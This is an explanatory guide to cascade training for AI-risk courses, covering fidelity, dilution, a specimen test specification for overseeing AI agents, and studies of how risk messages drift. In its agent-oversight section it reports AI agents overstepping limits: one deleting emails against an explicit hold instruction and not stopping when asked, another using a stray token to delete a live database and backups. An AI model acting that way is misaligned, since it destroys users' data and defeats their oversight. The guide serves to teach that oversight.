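# Training trainers to teach AI risk: how accuracy is lost between tiers and how to keep it

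## What a training cascade is and what fidelity means

In a training cascade, or train-the-trainer programme, experts train a small group of people who go on to train others, in one step or several. Each level is called a tier, starting with the experts at tier 0. The last tier consists of the final learners, who are meant to use the content rather than teach it. The alternative is direct training, in which the experts teach the final learners themselves.

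India is using a four-step training cascade for its 2027 census. Experts trained 100 national trainers, who trained about 2,000 master trainers, who trained about 45,000 field trainers. In May 2026 the field trainers were teaching about 3.1 million enumerators and supervisors in about 80,000 batches. These figures come from *Nearly 6.40 lakh villages will be covered in census* (2026), an article in the government magazine New India Samachar.

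| Tier | Who | Number | People per trainer in the tier above | Final learners downstream of each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | National trainers | 100 | – | 31,000 |
| 2 | Master trainers | 2,000 | 20 | 1,550 |
| 3 | Field trainers | 45,000 | 22.5 | 69 |
| 4 | Enumerators and supervisors | 3,100,000 | 69 | – |

(The usual meaning of "master trainer" is a person whom the experts train directly in order to train others. The Indian census gives the title to people one tier further down.)

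A trainer in the table who teaches 20 or even 69 people does a few weeks' work at most. The training reaches so many people because the steps multiply. The Press Information Bureau's *Census 2027* (2026), a government factsheet, again lists more than 80,000 batches for the second phase of the census. In Gujarat, each course in that phase lasts three days, according to IANS's *Gujarat* (2026), a news agency report from December. If the 100 national trainers had to teach every second-phase batch themselves at that length, each would teach 800 courses over 2,400 days, or more than nine years of weekdays.

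Mistakes multiply in the same way. A field trainer who misunderstands a census question can mislead about 69 people, and a national trainer who misunderstands it can mislead 31,000 through the trainers below. The census office has tried to guard against this with written manuals in 19 languages.

### Origin in wartime industry

The first reported use of cascade training was in American war factories, according to *An evaluation of the implementation of cascade training for suicide prevention* (Gask, Coupe and Green, 2019). The United States government set up the Training Within Industry service in August 1940 to help manufacturers who lacked the skilled workers to fill their orders. Its staff began as consultants who visited plants and worked on whatever problem they found. Huntzinger's *The Roots of Lean* describes how quickly this overloaded them. The service's district heads decided to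 give up most of the consulting and concentrate on supervisors. They would write one standard method and then, in the words of the service's final report, "train the people who will train other people" to use it. They called this the multiplier principle.

The War Manpower Commission's *Management and Skilled Supervision* (1944), a pamphlet for plant managers, describes how it worked. The service prepared a representative of the plant in one week. The new trainer then taught groups of ten supervisors in five two-hour sessions. The first session explained a four-step method, and the supervisors spent the remaining eight hours practising it on problems from their own departments. One of the courses, Job Instruction, taught supervisors how to train new workers, so the cascade extended to the shop floor.

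The service allowed its trainers little freedom. They worked from a manual in type large enough to read from five feet away, with symbols marking what to stress and what to write on the blackboard, and every page of the Job Instruction manual carried a warning not to rely on memory. A trainer who departed from the text could lose the licence to teach. The service also had an early form of certification, the rule that nobody may train others before passing an assessment of observed performance. In *Training Industry In America*, instructors describe comparing their notes on each candidate and turning down three of the first twenty, whom they advised to study more and attend another institute. Twelve of the seventeen who passed went on to a further course for people who would train trainers.

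By September 1945 the service had issued 1,750,650 certificates in 16,511 plants and unions. That total covers several courses, so a supervisor who took two probably counts twice. The service never had enough instructors. In *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, Bianchi and Giorcelli (2021) found that 48 percent of the 11,575 firms that applied received no training. After the war the American occupation authorities brought the courses to Japan, where four instructors spent six months preparing 35 "master instructors". According to Huntzinger, almost 100,000 instructors had been certified there by 1995.

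### Why organisations still choose cascades

The wartime reasons for using cascades still hold in many places, and the main one is usually a shortage of experts. *Training and HIV-Treatment Scale-Up* (McCarthy, O'Brien and Rodriguez, 2006) describes health services that had to teach a new treatment to large numbers of staff. Mozambique, Rwanda and Tanzania each had at most five physicians per 100,000 people, compared with 256 in the United States. Every clinician who left a clinic to teach or attend a course added to the shortage. A cascade let the training take place at scattered sites without sending the same few experts to all of them.

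Cascades also appeal to ministries and donors because a modest outlay on the first workshop seems to get a very large number of people trained quickly. *A Tale of Two Teachers* (Burns, 2014), a critical essay on teacher training in poor countries, compares this appeal to catnip. It objects in particular that programmes report how many teachers they trained but not how many ever used what they learned. The cost per person who does anything differently may therefore be high even when the cost per person trained is low.

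A cascade also allows local ownership. Training Within Industry, a wartime service, entered a plant only at the management's invitation and preferred a trainer from the plant's own staff. In the Scottish programme that Gask and colleagues studied, a suicide prevention course for health workers, local health boards helped choose the trainers. The programme encouraged those trainers to adapt the sessions to local needs, provided they kept the role-play and the video feedback. A local trainer knows the audience and will still be there next year. But trainers who are free to adapt a course can also change what it teaches, and the two programmes handled that conflict in nearly opposite ways.

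### Three things fidelity can refer to

Fidelity is how closely what people teach, learn or do at a given tier matches what the originators intended. A programme can do well on one of these three and badly on another.

A hypothetical office course teaches agent oversight, which is what a person does to limit, check, stop and report on an AI agent's actions. AI agents are AI systems that use tools and accounts to carry out tasks in several steps, for example by sending email or running code. One item in the course reads, "If the agent does something you did not ask for, stop it first, then report it."

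Delivery is whether the trainer teaches that item, and it is measured with a session checklist. An observer sits in on the session or listens to a recording, and marks whether each item the originators want taught was taught correctly, taught in part, taught wrongly or left out. A form with only a "covered" box cannot distinguish a correct explanation from a false one, and a form that trainers fill in about themselves also raises the usual doubts about self-report.

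Measuring what the learner knows afterwards requires a test, ideally with the same questions at every tier so that scores can be compared down the chain. Some questions should include plausible but false versions of the item ("report it first, and wait for instructions"), because a learner who has picked up a wrong rule needs different help from one who hasn't picked up any rule.

The learner's later behavior is the hardest outcome to measure, and changing it is usually the point of the training. Measuring it means watching the learner at work, or setting up a realistic task in which an AI agent starts emailing the wrong list, and scoring what the learner does against a standard. Training Within Industry did a version of this by surveying each plant before a course, three months after it and then yearly until 1945, to record whether the plant followed eleven management practices. Bianchi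 and Giorcelli drew on those records.

The wartime Job Instruction method already separated teaching, learning and later performance. Supervisors were to present the operation, have the worker do the job and explain each key point aloud, then leave the worker alone and check back often. The method's slogan, "If the worker hasn't learned, the instructor hasn't taught", treats teaching and learning as one. That is a good belief for an instructor, but it doesn't help someone find a fault in a cascade, because an instructor can deliver every item correctly to people who are exhausted or lack the background to follow.

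Results such as output or accident rates fall outside all three and have many other causes. In the service's last tally, 86 percent of plants reported production gains of 25 percent or more, but production was rising anyway during the war. Bianchi and Giorcelli compared trained firms with applicants that had received no training and estimated a 5.3 percent gain in sales within a year. Sales and production are different measures, but the contrast suggests how much a comparison group can matter.

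Many programmes instead ask participants to rate how satisfied and how confident they feel, which measures none of the three. A satisfied learner may have enjoyed a session that left out the difficult half, and a learner who has learned a false rule can be as confident as one who has learned the true one. Burns describes Ismail, a teacher in rural Andhra Pradesh who came back delighted from a week of technology training, with the duty of training the other teachers in his group of schools. He had little working equipment and nobody to practise with. He was relieved when no one seemed to remember that duty, and his own skills faded. A form handed out on the last day of the workshop would have recorded a success. Organisers can still learn from ratings that the room was too cold or the pace too fast.

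### Four ways a cascade falls short

Dilution is the loss of content between tiers, which happens when trainers drop, shorten or simplify parts. McCarthy and colleagues warn that information thins as trainers get further from the original source. Dilution shows up on a checklist as missing items and on a test as questions learners cannot answer. It can be hard to distinguish from permitted adaptation. Of the 148 sessions the Scottish trainers ran, 18 covered only two of the course's four modules, but the course allowed flexible delivery of "up to" four. Whether those 18 were diluted depends on what the originators considered essential.

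Distortion occurs when learners receive a false or exaggerated version of the original content. "Stop the agent, then report it" might become "never let an agent send email", or "the agent will stop itself if something goes wrong". Learners then give wrong answers with some confidence, and average scores can hide this if the test has no questions designed to catch it. For safety content, distortion may well be worse than dilution, since a person who knows they lack a rule can ask for it.

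Some trainers never train anyone. The education writer Mackenzie, whom Gask and colleagues cite, calls this the "sponge", where a person soaks up the training and passes nothing on. McCarthy and colleagues found that clinics often expected staff to return from a course and teach their colleagues, but that this rarely happened. As a result, the training reaches fewer people. If half of India's field trainers had stayed at home, more than 1.5 million enumerators and supervisors would have gone untaught. Every checklist from the sessions that did take place could still have looked perfect, so the problem can be found only by comparing the number of sessions held with the number of trainers.

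Even after a sound session, learners forget what they have no occasion to use. A test on the last afternoon cannot detect this, so the organiser has to test again weeks or months later. Trainers forget too. If a trainer learns a course in January and first teaches it in June without a manual, they pass on only what they remember, and the next tier receives a diluted or distorted version.

### Effect sizes

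Studies of training use different tests, so researchers often convert their results to a common scale, the effect size in standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation describes how widely a measurement is spread around its average. Suppose the men of one town average 175 cm in height with a standard deviation of 7 cm, which means that about two thirds of them are between 168 and 182 cm. The men of the next town average 178.5 cm. The effect size is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation:

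(178.5 − 175) / 7 = 0.5 SD

If heights in each town follow the usual bell curve, the average man in the second town is taller than about 69 percent of the men in the first. If the difference were 0.2 SD, he would be taller than 58 percent of them, and few visitors would notice the difference.

Training effects are measured the same way. If learners' test scores have a standard deviation of 12 points and the trained group averages 6 points more than an untrained one, the effect is again 0.5 SD. If direct training achieves 0.5 SD and a cascade achieves 0.2 SD on the same test with similar learners, the cascade has kept two fifths of the gain. The scale has a weakness for safety teaching because it describes an average over the whole test. A group can gain 0.5 SD even if every member gets the question about stopping the agent wrong.

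### What other subjects can say about AI risk

Most measurements of cascades come from schools and health services and concern subjects such as reading lessons or clinical skills. AI risk, the possibility that AI systems cause harm through error, through misuse or by acting against the intentions of the people who run them, is a different kind of subject. Training Within Industry taught basic, accepted principles from manuals that changed little, whereas instructions for overseeing an AI agent can go out of date between one tier and the next. The experts at tier 0 also disagree on some questions about AI risk, so a checklist writer has no agreed sentence to check against on those questions. Burns acknowledged that research was lacking but expected cascades to work better for simple ideas than for complex ones, and AI risk includes both.

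Some findings from other subjects should still apply to AI risk. Lack of time to teach is a problem for trainers in any subject, and unused knowledge fades whether it concerns HIV drugs or software. It is much less certain that the losses will be the same size, or that remedies that depend on stable content will work as well. Anyone planning to teach AI risk through a cascade therefore needs to work out which results they can rely on and which they would have to measure again with AI content and their own learners.

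## Deciding what must reach the last learner unchanged

A checklist can catch losses only if someone has first written down what counts as a loss. Before recruiting trainers, the designer of a cascade should therefore define the core content, which is the set of statements and skills that must reach final learners unchanged. AI risk mixes settled facts with disputed claims, details that soon go out of date, and practical skills, so a plain list of facts is not enough. Each kind of content goes wrong differently and needs a different type of test item.

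### Four kinds of content

Stable facts are statements that experts accept and that the next product release is unlikely to change. One is that a fluent, confident answer from an AI system can be false. Another is that an agent told not to delete anything can still delete files if its account has permission to. Such facts are worth teaching even if they look obvious. When the Central Square Foundation, an Indian education charity, asked teachers how AI works, about half described it as a search engine, according to EdTech Hub. Someone who believes that may assume that every answer comes from a page somebody wrote.

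When a claim is disputed, trainers have to teach the uncertainty along with it. The main dispute is over how likely AI is to cause severe harm. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for the research on neural networks that underlies today's AI. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could lead to human extinction, but LeCun dismisses the idea. A core item might read, "Leading researchers disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate it." A trainer who leaves out the disagreement teaches something false, whichever side they take. A smaller dispute is over how much experienced professionals over-rely on AI in their own field.

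Dated facts describe what current models and products do, so they can become wrong. In early August 2026, a trainer could correctly say that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked users to approve its actions by default. From August 14, new sessions on several plans instead used an automated check that lets through actions it classes as safe (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Examples of AI mistakes also go out of date. For a 2024 experiment, Puppart and Aru picked four maths puzzles for seventh and eighth graders that ChatGPT got wrong (*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, 2025). A trainer who tried those puzzles live today to show what AI can't do would probably see it solve them.

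Every fact that can go out of date needs a date, a person responsible for it and a place where learners can find the current version, since some will be outdated before they reach the last tier. At the EdTech Hub event, Jayna Devani of OpenAI argued for avoiding training on particular tools altogether and building teachers' judgement instead. That works for evaluating an answer but less well in an emergency, when a person needs to know which button stops the agent on the screen.

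Skills are the fourth kind. Limiting an agent's access is one, and stopping an agent is another.

### Overseeing an agent, step by step

Two incidents from 2026 make good teaching cases because a different step failed in each. In February, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had behaved well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but this time it deleted more than 200 emails (TechBriefly, 2026). Willison (2026) describes a screenshot in which Yue asks the agent what it is doing while it keeps running commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer that hosted it, where she "killed all the processes on the host" (IBTimes UK, *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a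 Bomb'*).

The other incident happened too fast for anyone to intervene. In April, Jer Crane of PocketOS, a small software company, gave a coding agent a routine task in a staging environment, a practice area separate from the live system. A credential did not match, and the agent looked for a way round the problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file, according to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026). It then deleted the company's live database and the backups in nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Crane said the hosting company, Railway, allowed the deletion without any confirmation, and Railway later said it had restored the data, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

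The skill breaks down into five steps that an assessor can see:

1. Grant the least access the task needs. The learner opens the agent's settings and removes every account, folder and permission that the task does not require. Passwords and tokens in files the agent can open also count as access, as Crane discovered.
2. Read a proposed action before approving it. The learner says what the action will change, whether the task calls for it and whether anyone could undo it. Sometimes the prompt doesn't give enough to go on. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", a command that looks routine and runs whatever code the script contains. A learner who cannot tell what a command does should refuse it or ask someone.
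3. Check the result against an independent source. The learner opens the sent-mail folder or the original document instead of asking the agent whether the job is done.
4. Stop the agent. The learner finds the stop control before the task starts, uses it when needed and confirms that activity has ceased. Yue's question in the chat did not stop anything.
5. Report the fault. The report gives the task, what the agent did, the time and the log. The agent's own account may go in too, but it is weak evidence. Crane's agent produced a fluent confession and Yue's promised that it would not happen again, and neither statement changed what the agent had permission to do.

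Reading the agent's plan does not replace the second step. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes experienced developers who treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do.

Products differ in how much of this they leave to the user. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes OpenAI's Operator agent, which asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. A course can keep the five steps fixed and teach each product's controls from a sheet marked with the date it was written.

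### How well people supervise AI

People tend to approve permission prompts, even dangerous ones. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The company's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had none of their own files at stake, so careful people working on their own files may do better. Even so, the decline over a session is hard to explain except by habit.

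In real use, Anthropic's customers approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most commands are harmless. But the same customers reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents. People seem to read more carefully when requests are rare and concern something they understand, which is a reason to teach learners to save their attention for actions that delete, send, spend or expose something.

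Software practitioners describe similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of them and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 20.6 percent said they approved by default and 33.6 percent said they had grown less careful over time. The true figures are probably worse, since people were describing their own diligence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files and traces 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval.

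A large cascade is more likely to train people outside the software industry. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 such people supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action let through 40.3 percent of the actions that went beyond the task. They were selective, with 88 percent allowing an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight but only 21 percent allowing a public post about the trip.

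Another group in Yan's experiment set standing rules in advance (allow, ask or never) for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. These participants blocked less. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the out-of-task actions they had to decide on. They felt as much in control as everyone else. Nothing real was at stake, and some of the extra actions were arguably helpful, so an approval was not always a mistake. Even so, a course should not assume that writing rules protects people who expect to decide later.

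With AI that only gives advice, the corresponding failure is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Researchers disagree about how far it affects experts. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker where experts did something close to their real job. However, a 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, suggests that experts are susceptible. In the trial, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. Those who received sound advice averaged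 84.9 percent, and those who received errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3 percent.

### What training changed

All of those physicians had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which included critical evaluation of AI output. The training did not make them immune, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

The most encouraging result comes from a two-hour workshop at a French middle school, reported in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026). Pupils predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the response and revised the prompt. Two days later, they and a comparison group solved science problems with a chatbot. Half of the prompts the researchers suggested left out important information. After accepting one of these poor prompts, workshop pupils asked a follow-up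 question 59.2 percent of the time, against 27.9 percent in the comparison group, and their final scores were modestly higher. The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, not at random, and 27 workshop pupils missed the test, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the pupils tested.

Puppart and Aru did assign students at random, but there were only 36, and the lesson was a text that took about four minutes to read. Students then accepted or rejected ChatGPT's suggestions for eight maths puzzles, and half of the suggestions were wrong. Those who had read the text accepted 48.7 percent of the wrong suggestions, compared with 55.9 percent in the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain. They also rejected 36.8 percent of the correct suggestions, compared with 19.1 percent. Overall, the readers made the right choice on about 57 percent of puzzles and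 the control group on about 62 percent.

Warnings alone may make people suspicious of everything. Peters and Scharlau tested this with image classification and found that urging people to be sceptical of AI advice tended to worsen their performance, according to TRR 318, their research project. A short lesson about where the danger lies can apparently have a more selective effect. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues showed Australian adults an animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. Both reduced people's intention to ask riskier questions without changing their intention to ask safer ones, though intentions are easier to shift than behaviour.

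The longer, practical workshop did better than the short text, but the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the result to practice. None of these experiments trained anyone to oversee an agent, so they give designers no figure for what an hour of practice at limiting or stopping one achieves. Designers can already include correct outputs and legitimate actions in every test, so that a learner who rejects everything doesn't get full marks.

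### Core and adaptable components

Implementation researchers study what happens to tested programmes in ordinary use. They divide a programme into core components, which they think produce the effect, and adaptable ones, such as examples, language and scheduling, but they disagree about how much belongs in each group.

Those who favour strict fidelity argue that the evidence applies only to the tested version. Once a trainer changes it, nobody knows whether it works, and trainers who are short of time are likely to cut the practice, which takes longest. Those who favour adaptation reply that workplaces differ and that people ignore material that doesn't fit their work. Fidele Hagenimana of Rising Academies made a similar case at the EdTech Hub event. Teachers in Rwanda had helped redesign an AI teaching assistant so that it asked about class size and disabilities before producing a lesson,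 and its pronunciation guidance switched from a Western accent to East African speech. Hagenimana argued that spreading this kind of participation matters more than spreading the tool. The argument is plausible, but it comes from one practitioner and isn't supported by a measured gain in learning.

Comparing trainers who adapted the material with trainers who did not reveals little about the effect of adapting, because trainers choose whether to adapt. A confident trainer may adapt a session well but would have had good results anyway, while a struggling one may drop an exercise because the session is running late. A fair test would randomly assign trainers to a fixed or a flexible version. Designers also rarely know which components produce the effect, since finding out means removing them one at a time, so the components they call "core" are often just the ones they believe matter.

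In AI risk training, the designer can fix the claims, the steps and their order, and leave the setting open. An accountant can practise on invoices and a teacher on messages to parents. But a new example can change the lesson without anyone noticing. If a trainer replaces an agent that deletes records with one that misspells a name, learners still practise stopping an agent, but they no longer learn why they must stop it before doing anything else. So the designer should also state what any substitute example must contain, in this case an action that nobody can undo. The Scottish suicide prevention course set a similar limit on changes to its role-play and video feedback.

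### AI literacy frameworks and tests

Existing frameworks are useful for finding gaps in a draft core. The AILit Framework of the European Commission and the OECD defines AI literacy as "the technical knowledge, durable skills, and future-ready attitudes" that people need in a world influenced by AI (quoted in Marzano Research's *Teaching AI Literacy*, 2026), which is too broad to test line by line. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) sorts existing measures into four domains: knowledge and use, checking what an AI claims, relying on AI to the right degree, and operational control of agents. A person can do well in one domain and badly in another. Operational control covers decisions such as limiting permissions, reviewing a plan, restarting or escalating, and asking for evidence that work is finished.

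Most tests are weakest on those decisions. Of the 16 AI literacy scales in an earlier review that Verí cites, 13 use self-ratings. Verí pooled three studies that gave the same people a self-rating scale and an objective test, and found a correlation of 0.055, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The three studies came from a single research programme, but a separate team also found a low correlation. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave 288 teachers in Taiwan both kinds of measure, built on the same framework.

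Multiple-choice tests are better than self-ratings and easy enough to repeat at every tier. Verí reports that scores on one such test, the 20-item GLAT, predicted people's performance on tasks with generative AI better than their self-ratings did. Zhang and colleagues set their questions in realistic scenarios. In one, test-takers choose which of four classroom tasks suits a high "temperature", the setting that makes a chatbot's output more varied. Such questions measure knowledge, but a written test can't show that someone is able to stop an agent.

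That requires an assessor to watch people work. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes CollabSkill, a research instrument for observing workers as they use agents on tasks from their own occupations. Verí found no validated test for individuals that covers all the agent-control decisions, so designers will have to write their own items and test them first on a few experts and a few untrained people. An item that the experts fail, or that everyone passes, needs rewriting.

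### A specimen core specification

The following page is for a hypothetical office whose staff use an AI agent for email and files. Lines 1 and 2 are stable facts, line 3 is a disputed claim, line 4 is a dated fact and the rest are skills.

| Core line | Test item | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A fluent, confident answer can be false. | The learner receives a source document and two well-written AI answers, one with a wrong figure. | Marks the wrong figure and leaves the correct answer alone. |
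| 2. An instruction to an agent is not a lock. | "You told the agent not to delete anything. Could it still delete a file?" | Says yes, if it has permission, and says to remove the permission. |
| 3. Leading researchers disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate it. | "A colleague asks you whether AI is going to wipe us out. What do you say?" | Says that experts disagree, describes a view on each side and presents no forecast as settled. |
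| 4. On December 5, 2026, our agent asks before emailing anyone outside the company but not before moving files. | "What will the agent do without asking you? How would you check that this is still true?" | Answers correctly and opens the dated settings sheet. |
| 5. Give the agent only the access the task needs. | The task is to summarise one folder. The agent starts with access to email, calendar and all files. | Leaves read-only access to that folder and nothing else. |
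| 6. Read an action before approving it. | The agent proposes four actions. Two belong to the task and two do not. | Approves the first two and refuses the others. |
| 7. Check the result somewhere other than the agent's report. | The agent reports 12 invitations sent. The sent folder holds 11. | Opens the folder and identifies the missing invitation. |
| 8. If the agent does something you did not ask for, stop it first. | The agent starts emailing the wrong list. | Uses the stop control within 15 seconds and confirms that sending has ceased, before contacting anyone. |
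| 9. Then report it. | The exercise continues from line 8. | Sends the named contact the task, what the agent did, the time and the log. |

A learner has to pass every line, because someone who fails to stop the agent could still get a good total. Verí proposes rules like this, in which strength in one area cannot make up for failure in another, but presents them as a design that still needs validation. The 15 seconds in line 8 are also a starting guess, to be adjusted to how fast the office's agent works. Line 5 comes first among the skills because no time limit would have helped Crane.

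Line 6 has four actions so that learners rarely pass by guessing. A learner who chooses at random whether to approve or refuse each one has a one in sixteen chance of passing, and a learner who approves or refuses all four fails.

Line 3 needs the most care in marking. This answer passes: "Some of the top researchers think it could happen and others think that's far-fetched. Nobody can work out the odds. Personally I'm worried." Learners may give an opinion as long as it is clearly an opinion. "Experts put it at 10 percent" and "It's science fiction" both fail. "Nobody knows, so there's no need to worry" also fails, because it treats uncertainty as reassurance. The item asks for a spoken reply to a colleague because that is how learners will pass the claim on, and people tend to alter accounts of risk when they repeat them.

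The assessor should first ask for that reply without giving the learner access to an AI system. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with questions that the available AI usually got wrong. Of the people working without the AI, 44 percent were willing to admit they did not know an answer, compared with 3 percent of those who had it. For a harder version of the item, the assessor could therefore show the learner a chatbot's reply that gives a precise percentage for the chance of catastrophe, then ask what the learner would now tell the colleague.

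## How accounts of risk change as people retell them

A learner who gives a careful answer about AI and catastrophe may hear a colleague repeat it the next day in a different form. Psychologists study such changes with transmission chains. One person reads a text and retells it to a second person, who has not read it. The second retells it to a third, and so on. Researchers record each version and compare it with the earlier ones. They can also compare several chains that start from the same text to see which changes recur and which are accidents of one person's memory.

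The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced this method, known as serial reproduction, in 1932. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) recounts how his British participants gradually reshaped a Native American story to fit their own culture as they passed it on. The 2015 study used the same method to find out what happens to a message about danger.

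### Facts fade faster than the slant

Moussaïd and colleagues ran 15 chains of about ten people each. The participants discussed triclosan, an antibacterial agent with disputed side effects that almost none of them had heard of. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles with differing views of triclosan. The researchers then removed the articles, and a second person came in to discuss triclosan with the first for as long as they liked. The second person then talked to a third, and so on. The researchers recorded the conversations and tracked 61 pieces of information through them.

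In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the second conversation and three reached the last, all distorted. People added seven new pieces, two of which survived to the end. Across all the chains, losses were heaviest at the first two positions. After that, each piece had about a one in five chance of disappearing at each step.

The chains also became less alike. In the first conversations of any two chains, on average 53 percent of the information in one was missing from the other. By the tenth conversation, the average was 87 percent. One chain now focused on Greenpeace protests and another on breast-feeding.

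Two coders separately marked each sentence as positive, negative or neutral about triclosan. Both positive and negative statements became rarer, but the positive ones declined faster. According to the curves the researchers fitted, speakers at the tenth position made about 24 percent as many negative statements as those at the first, and only 11 percent as many positive ones. People tended to keep the part of the message that matched their own view of whether triclosan was dangerous or safe, though the correlation was weak (0.25).

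Listeners, in turn, moved towards the slant of what they heard. Moussaïd and colleagues describe this with a formula:

new rating = old rating + s × (negative share of the message − old rating)

Ratings run from 0 ("not dangerous at all") to 1 ("extremely dangerous"), and the negative share leaves out neutral sentences. The strength of influence is s, which the researchers estimated at 0.45. Someone with a rating of 0.4 who hears a message that is 80 percent negative would move to 0.4 + 0.45 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.58. The estimate is shaky, because the line they fitted to their data would put the same person at only 0.44. The old rating also came from a question about chemicals in food and cosmetics, because people could not rate a substance they had never heard of.

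The researchers then simulated longer chains in which each speaker adds or drops statements to suit their own view. After 50 retellings, most messages had become strongly negative or strongly positive, depending largely on the group's initial beliefs. The researchers built this behaviour into the simulation, so the results are not further evidence that real speakers behave this way. But the simulation suggests that the real chains may have moved towards alarm because the participants were already fairly worried, with an average rating of about 0.65 before the experiment.

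### Showing people the original again

*Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) tested whether handing out the original text again corrects a message that has gone wrong halfway down a chain. The study put 154 people in 14 chains. Seven chains dealt with food additives and seven with nuclear energy, a typical "dread risk", which is one that people see as uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic. The first person in each chain read four articles, about 1,500 words in total, that balanced positive and negative statements, and then wrote a message for the next person.

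After the fifth person, each chain split into two branches of three people. In one branch, the sixth person received only the fifth person's message. In the other, the sixth person also received the original articles.

The articles improved accuracy. People who saw them distorted 20 percent of the statements, compared with 61 percent for those who did not, and they also introduced more new statements. But in the nuclear chains, their messages were more negative than the messages that started the chains, and not significantly less negative than those of people who had not seen the articles. The second comparison used seven messages of each kind, so it could have missed a moderate improvement.

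Overall, 74 percent of the positive and negative statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65 percent for food additives. Jagiello and Hills conclude that dreaded topics turn negative more quickly. Negativity rose reliably along the nuclear chains and not along the food-additive chains, but the difference between the two trends was not statistically significant.

The result suggests that sending the original manual to every tier of a cascade will do more to keep the facts accurate than to reduce the slant. A trainer who has already heard an alarming version can find plenty in a balanced text to support it. Background knowledge may offer some protection, since people who said they knew more about the topic passed on less negative messages and changed their own views less. However, they rated their own knowledge, and in the nuclear chains the link between those ratings and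 how negative their messages were could be due to chance.

### When reassurance travels faster

Messages about danger do not always become more alarming as people pass them on. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, people facing a possible disaster could send "safe" or "danger" signals to their neighbours in a network. Safe signals spread faster than danger signals, even when the safe signals were false. In a later experiment, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, groups played several rounds. When a disaster was coming, false safe signals spread further than warnings in the first round, but warnings spread further after that.

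These players passed on simple signals, so we can learn little from the experiments about how an explanation changes. But they do give a reason to doubt that a course on AI risk can only drift towards panic. People who have never seen an AI agent go wrong may be more like the first-round players.

### Language models as retellers

Trainers now use language models to shorten, simplify and translate their materials, so software does some of the retelling in a cascade. Researchers have tested models in the same kind of chain.

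In Perez, Kovač and colleagues' *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), models processed a text 50 times in a row. Texts changed less when the models were told to rephrase them than when they were told to take inspiration from them or continue them. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. Texts translated through French changed little, but after repeated translation through Thai, a news item about a lorry driver fined for losing a load of slabs became a story about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock. Tighter instructions reduced the distortion. The models in both studies are now well out of date, so the size of their errors is a poor guide to how current models would perform.

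In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to pass a text along a chain of 100 steps. At each step, they told the model to share the important parts of the text with the next AI agent. They repeated each chain 100 times.

| What they tracked | At the start | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Details in a news article | 26 | 8.8 |
| Length of the article in words | 195 | about 50 |
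| Viewpoints in a text on data privacy | 3 | 0.9 |
| Versions of that text that acknowledge trade-offs | 100% | 59% |
| Anxious posts that still read as anxious | 100% | 96% |

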